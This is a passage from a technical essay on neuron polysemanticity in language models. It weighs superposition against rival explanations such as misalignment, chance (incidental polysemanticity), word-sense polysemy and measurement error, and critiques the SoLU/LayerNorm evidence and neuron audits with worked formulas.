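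The few neurons that recurred were fairly specific to their task. Setting a task's own neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than setting another task's neurons to zero. For heads and blocks, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. The exception was a task in which the model had to name the recipient in sentences such as "Bilbo gave Sting to", which it did just as well without the task's neuron circuit.

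Neuron circuits for different tasks also barely overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions. It would be tempting to conclude that most of these neurons have only one role, but circuits this small would rarely overlap in any case. Two random sets of 2,242 neurons from Gemma-2-2B would share about

$$\frac{2242^2}{239{,}616} \approx 21$$

neurons, less than 1% of their combined membership. Suppose the model had random circuits of this size for 1,000 unrelated tasks. The average neuron would belong to about nine of them, but any two circuits would still typically share only about 21 neurons. A comparison of six tasks is therefore unlikely to reveal a neuron's other roles.

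### Reading and steering polysemantic neurons

A researcher explaining a task that involves only one of a neuron's meanings may not need to know the others. *Softmax Linear Units* and the later ratings assessed whether a neuron has one interpretation over a broad range of text, which is a much harder requirement to meet.

The forum post argues for this more modest goal. Its premise is that most neurons in Gemma-2-2B are polysemantic and that inspecting their activations one prompt at a time reveals little. It ranks neurons much as Arora and colleagues did, by the change in activation between two similar prompts multiplied by the effect on the answer. When the author compared activations across several prompts, the top neurons often had a recognisable role, such as tracking a place name or preparing the position where the answer goes.

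Changing the top 100 of these neurons shifted the relative score of the desired answer by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In another experiment, changing one neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15% on a prompt where the model had favoured "Austin".

The work took about 20 hours and covered one model and a few kinds of prompt, and the post describes its results as exploratory. It reports that highly ranked neurons had sharper activation peaks than average, but the ranking favours neurons whose activation changes a lot, so some of that difference is expected. Steering also has limits within a single task. A small increase in one neuron's activation favoured "Austin" over "the", but large changes in either direction had the opposite effect.

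How much polysemanticity matters depends on how a researcher uses the neuron. A researcher explaining one answer can usually tell from the prompt which meaning is relevant, and changing the neuron's activation on that prompt doesn't affect the model's answers to other prompts. But a researcher who uses the neuron to detect a topic in all text, or sets it to zero permanently, also has to account for its other meanings.

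Li and Subramani's results suggest that permanent changes could have substantial side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, four of the six tasks each lost, on average, between 26% and 31% of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was removed. Some of this damage may come from shared neurons that help the model choose a lettered answer, rather than from neurons with unrelated meanings, because three of the four tasks are multiple-choice tests.

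## How much of the polysemanticity superposition has to explain

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but at least four other explanations would fit similar evidence, and it matters in practice which is right. If a layer's features lie at an angle to its neurons, a change of coordinates would give each feature its own axis, but this is impossible if the layer has more features than neurons. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the evidence, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

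### Five explanations of one neuron

One of the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Each explanation of polysemanticity accounts for this neuron differently and makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Account of this neuron | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | The layer represents more than 512 features, and these four share a neuron | A decoder can recover more than 512 features, and preventing neurons from sharing makes the model worse |
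| Misalignment | The layer represents 512 features or fewer, but their directions don't line up with the neurons | A change of coordinates gives every feature its own axis |
| Chance | Other neurons were free, but these features happened to settle on the same one | Some neurons are unused, and retraining from a new starting point groups different features |
| Unrecognised concept | The four kinds of text share a property that people don't notice or have no word for | A single rule predicts the neuron's activations on new text |
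| Measurement error | The neuron responds to one feature, and the method made it look mixed | Another rater, text sample or scoring method gives a different verdict |

Several of these can be true of the same neuron, and the last two certainly occur. Neuron 8883 in Llama looked like a mixture until a description based on fragments such as "ab" and "LAB" predicted its strong activations. But it is hard to imagine a similar rule that covers both HTTP requests and Korean text.

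Misalignment is the hardest to tell apart from superposition, since neurons can look just as mixed when there are no more features than neurons. But an elementwise nonlinearity gives features a reason to line up with neurons, so misalignment needs a cause. A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, suggests three. Training may stop at a solution that works well but mixes features needlessly. Two features that often occur together may share a neuron because the model gains little by separating them. And some computations work best with mixed neurons. For example, a layer can multiply two numbers using

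$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

with some neurons that respond to $x+y$ and others that respond to $x-y$. A network with four neurons learned roughly this solution. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find that every neuron responds to both and might call them all polysemantic, although four neurons are more than enough for two numbers.

Noise during training is another possible cause of polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, leads to redundant representations. Because any neuron may be switched off, the model performs better if it stores each feature in several neurons, and those neurons then have to respond to other features as well.

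### How two features can settle on one neuron by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a toy model with $n$ features and $m \ge n$ neurons.

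Each training input contains exactly one feature, which the model has to reproduce. Feature $i$ has a vector $W_i$ with one weight for each neuron. When feature $i$ is present, the model's output for feature $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$, so its answers are perfect if

$$\lVert W_i \rVert = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad W_i \cdot W_j \le 0 \text{ for every } j \neq i.$$

Giving each feature its own neuron meets these conditions. Two features can also share a neuron if one has a weight of 1 and the other −1. The product of their weights is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so neither feature affects the other's output.

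All the weights start out as random numbers, so at first every feature uses every neuron a little. A penalty on activations, with strength $\lambda$, then concentrates each feature on one neuron. Ignoring interference from other features and a constant factor, the size of a weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)|W_{ik}| - \lambda.$$

The first term is larger for larger weights, while the penalty is the same for all of them, so weights above $\lambda / (1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)$ grow and smaller ones shrink. If $\lambda$ is 0.00001, the threshold rises from 0.001 when $\lVert W_i \rVert^2$ is 0.99 to 0.1 when it is 0.9999. The threshold keeps rising until only one weight is left, usually the one that started largest.

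Two features collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron, which has a probability of $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

For 1,000 features and 4,000 neurons, the expected number of collisions, in which two features share a neuron, is about 125. Only half of these should produce a polysemantic neuron, because when the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $n^2/4m$, or 62, which is 1.6% of the layer and about 7% of the neurons in use.

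The researchers tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The predicted number of polysemantic neurons falls from 64 to 4 as the number of neurons increases over that range, and the experiments agreed fairly well. The predicted share is highest, at a quarter, when there are as many neurons as features. In this toy model, chance can't make most neurons polysemantic unless features outnumber neurons.

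Adding neurons should also affect the two kinds of polysemanticity differently. A layer with 1,000 features no longer needs superposition once it has 1,000 neurons, but it would need 250,000 neurons to bring the expected number of incidental polysemantic neurons down to one.

### Whether this happens in language models

Language models are rarely trained with a penalty on activations, but Lecomte and colleagues also found incidental polysemanticity when they replaced the penalty with noise. A bigger difference from language models is that the toy model's neurons can be strongly negative, which two features need in order to share a neuron in this way. Neurons in ungated layers with ReLU or GELU can't be strongly negative. Neurons in gated layers can, but an audit that treats the two signs as separate units, as Transluce's does, would record such a shared neuron as two monosemantic units.

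Features can also share a neuron if they never occur in the same context. The rest of the model can then use the context to tell them apart, even if both activate the neuron positively. In the example above, up to 125 pairs could then survive instead of 62.

A reader of the preliminary report objected that the training inputs never contain two features at once. When both features of a pair are present, their activations cancel and the model detects neither. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features could occur together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that this needed testing. If each feature appears independently in one input in 1,000, both appear in only one in a million, so separating them would barely reduce the training loss.

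The evidence from trained models is ambiguous. Only about 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium recurred across training runs. This is what we would expect if polysemanticity arose by chance, but superposition and misalignment between features and neurons could also produce different neurons in each run. Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of neurons never fired in some layers of an OPT model with 66 billion parameters. If the remaining neurons are polysemantic, features in those layers shared neurons while other neurons went unused. But a ReLU neuron that never fires receives no training signal, so the model may have been unable to use the dead neurons and had to fit its features into the live ones.

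*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes splitting a polysemantic neuron into two copies, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. This might remove the polysemanticity, but it wouldn't show what caused it. Splitting adds a neuron to the layer, so the features might separate even if superposition was the cause.

### Why a count of meanings is not enough

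To establish superposition, we need to know how many neurons each feature uses as well as how many features each neuron responds to. Imagine a grid with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature, and a mark wherever a neuron responds to a feature. If $N$ neurons respond to an average of $k$ features each, the grid has $kN$ marks. If $F$ features use an average of $r$ neurons each, it has $rF$ marks. These are the same marks, so

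$$kN = rF, \qquad \frac{F}{N} = \frac{k}{r}.$$

There are more features than neurons only if $k$ is greater than $r$. The toy-models paper by Elhage and colleagues describes two neurons that represent three features. One feature activates only the first neuron, another activates only the second, and the third activates both. The grid has four marks, so $k$ is 2 and $r$ is 4/3. In the earlier example of features with activations $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, $k$ and $r$ are both 2, and there are as many features as neurons.

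NeuronScope's average counts were about 2.3 meanings per neuron in Gemma and Qwen and about 5 in Llama. Even if we accept those counts, the number of features depends on $r$:

| Neurons per feature ($r$) | Features per neuron in the layer if $k = 2.3$ | Features per neuron in the layer if $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

Each entry is $F/N$, so a value below 1 means the layer has fewer features than neurons. A Llama layer with 14,336 neurons and five meanings per neuron would represent 71,680 features if each feature used one neuron, but only 7,168 if each used ten. Redundancy can therefore make every neuron highly polysemantic even in a layer with fewer features than neurons.

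No audit has measured $k$ and $r$ together. Gurnee and colleagues could often detect a feature by probing a single neuron, but other neurons may respond to the same feature, so $r$ may be greater than 1. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the Arabic feature's direction had substantial entries for 27 neurons.

Suppose that all 4,096 dictionary features in that model were real and distinct, and that each used 27 neurons. The layer would have eight features per neuron, so each neuron would respond to an average of $8 \times 27 = 216$ features. A rater reading a neuron's examples would list far fewer meanings, because raters notice only the strongest responses, while the count of 27 includes many small contributions. The two kinds of count therefore shouldn't be used in the same equation. We also can't use 4,096 to estimate $F$, because the researchers chose that number before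 training the autoencoder.

A full count of polysemantic neurons would need a nearly complete list of the layer's features, without duplicates. It would also need one threshold for what counts as a response, applied to every neuron-feature pair and to both positive and negative responses. The neurons would have to be the whole layer or a random sample of it, including any that never fire.

It would also need evidence that the features can be told apart. Shi and colleagues work through a layer with one neuron and two features, where the activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability $p$. A decoder with a ReLU recovers a share of each feature's variance equal to

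$$1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 99% if $p$ is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. A researcher who used only linear probes could therefore miss features that a later nonlinear layer can read.

This is the same arrangement as an incidental pair in the toy model, except that the toy model had other neurons free and here there are none. Examining the shared neuron alone can't distinguish the two cases. Whether an incidental pair counts as superposition also depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues count a set of features as superposed if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover them, so an incidental pair qualifies even in a layer with plenty of free neurons.

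### When two meanings share a word

A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about money and texts about rivers may be responding to the word itself. A method that compares meanings would count it as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested how much this affects measures of overlap between neurons.

They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses from text in which people had labelled each word's sense. They compared the MLP activations on pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sentences that shared only a word had more similar activations than sentences that shared only a meaning.

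Their main measure, $R_{\text{lex}}$, is the difference between those two similarities, divided by the difference between sharing both and sharing neither. If sharing a word adds $a$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $b$, then

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{a-b}{a+b},$$

and the word's share of the total is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word accounted for 87% of the total at first and 65% at the end.

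Much of this is expected, because the model starts with the same vector for "bank" whatever the word means. $R_{\text{lex}}$ was already 0.71 for those starting vectors. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret the rise to 0.74 as evidence that the model amplifies the effect, but the rise is small, and $R_{\text{lex}}$ is well below 0.71 in all the later layers.

They also looked for neurons that distinguish a word's senses. They counted a neuron if its average activations on the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations. In the 12-layer models (GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA), between 0.49% and 0.88% of neurons in each layer met this threshold. The paper describes the share as below 1% in all models, but its figure for the first layer of Pythia-1B is 1.8%.

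This is not an estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic. Two standard deviations is a demanding threshold, and lowering it to 1.5 roughly doubled the count. The test also compares the senses of one word at a time, so a neuron that does not distinguish the two senses of "bank" could still distinguish those of "match". With five sentences per sense, the minimum in this study, about 1.3% of neurons would pass by chance if their activations were normally distributed and did not depend on the word's sense. With ten, close to the study's average, about 0.03% would.

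Neurons below the threshold also carry information about a word's sense. A classifier that used random groups of GPT-2 neurons identified the right sense 69% of the time, compared with 91% for neurons above the threshold. Many neurons may therefore each carry a little information about a word's sense.

Neurons that respond reliably to a particular word could inflate a count of polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for such neurons in GPT-2. The correction removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a conservative estimate because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. They also report that about 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word, but that figure applies only to inputs containing words with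 several meanings.

One of the paper's diagrams labels the remaining overlap as genuine superposition. That label is too strong, because the correction would not remove overlap caused by misalignment or chance. Some of the neurons the correction does remove may also be polysemantic, since a neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" might also respond to an unrelated word.

The problem mainly affects automatic measures of overlap. The SoLU raters could accept a single word as a neuron's rule, so a neuron for "bank" would have passed. Similarly, Haider and colleagues point out that models split rare words into pieces, and that the same piece can occur in words with nothing else in common. A neuron that detects the piece would appear to respond to unrelated things.

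### What the LayerNorm result supports

Elhage and colleagues describe their SoLU experiment as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence favoring superposition over rival explanations. SoLU shrinks features that are spread across neurons, and using it alone made the models perform worse. Adding LayerNorm, which can enlarge those features again, restored performance. The models' performance therefore seemed to depend on features that didn't fit on single neurons.

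But SoLU would also cause problems in a layer where every feature has its own neuron. Suppose eight neurons represent one feature each, and an active feature produces an input of 4 and an inactive one an input of 0. If one feature is active, its activation after SoLU is about 3.5. If four are active, each activation falls to about 1.0, because the active neurons suppress one another. LayerNorm undoes much of this difference, making the gap between active and inactive neurons about 3.0 with one active feature and 2.0 with four. A model that often needs several features at once could therefore lose performance under SoLU and regain it with LayerNorm even if none of its neurons were polysemantic.

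Misalignment could also produce the result, since SoLU shrinks a feature spread across neurons whether or not there are more features than neurons. But the models were trained with SoLU from the start, so if there had been a neuron for every feature, training could have moved each feature onto its own neuron and avoided the loss. Misalignment therefore explains the result only if training failed to find that solution or the computation benefits from mixed neurons.

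LayerNorm may simply have made the models easier to train. Elhage and colleagues added it to correct the scale of the activations and improve training, and only later suspected that it brought back hidden features. Adding the same LayerNorm to a standard model would help test this. If performance improved by a similar amount, the recovery would be little evidence of superposition.

The informal check of the "left" and "right" neuron doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. More unrelated text appeared among its weak activations after LayerNorm, as superposition predicts. But when no neuron in a layer is strongly active, LayerNorm scales up the weak activations, which could equally come from misaligned features or noise.

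The result does support the weaker conclusion that the models depend on patterns of activity across several neurons that SoLU suppresses. A better test of superposition would be to train SoLU models without LayerNorm and with progressively wider MLP layers. If performance drops because the models have too few neurons, the drop should shrink as neurons are added. If it drops because features that are active together compete, extra neurons should help much less. Elhage and colleagues found a greater drop in larger models, but larger models probably represent more features as well as having more neurons.

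In Bricken and colleagues' models with only one active neuron at a time, neurons still responded to several features. This is harder to explain by misalignment, because a feature in such a model can't be spread over several neurons at once. If each feature always used the same neuron, $r$ would be 1, and an average of more than one feature per neuron, counting any neurons that never fire, would prove superposition. But a feature could use different neurons in different contexts.

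Experiments that gave networks more neurons provide some evidence that a shortage of neurons contributes to polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe work by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into several, each with fewer connections, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where neurons had been most polysemantic. Accuracy also rose in image classifiers. However, random splits worked nearly as well, and extra neurons could help for other reasons.

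### The range that the evidence allows

Superposition might account for none or all of the polysemanticity in a given layer, depending on how many neurons each feature uses. None of the audits can rule out either case.

Superposition seems likely to explain at least some polysemanticity. Training encourages features to line up with neurons, chance can account for at most a quarter of neurons in the toy model, and it would be surprising if text had no more useful properties than a layer has neurons. The forum post that lists the alternatives also concludes that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity. These are reasons to expect a large share, but they don't measure it.

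Even proof that a layer has more features than neurons wouldn't show how much of its polysemanticity is due to that shortage of neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 1,100 features, each feature uses one neuron, and no neuron has more than two features. Then only 100 neurons have to be polysemantic. If an audit finds 500 polysemantic neurons, another 400 must be unused, and the shortage explains only a fifth of the polysemanticity.

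The share that superposition has to explain also depends on which neurons we count. Among the neurons that an overlap score flags in GPT-2, correcting for shared words would lower the maximum share to about 90%, if the neurons this removes respond only to those words. Among neurons that really are polysemantic, the share could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.
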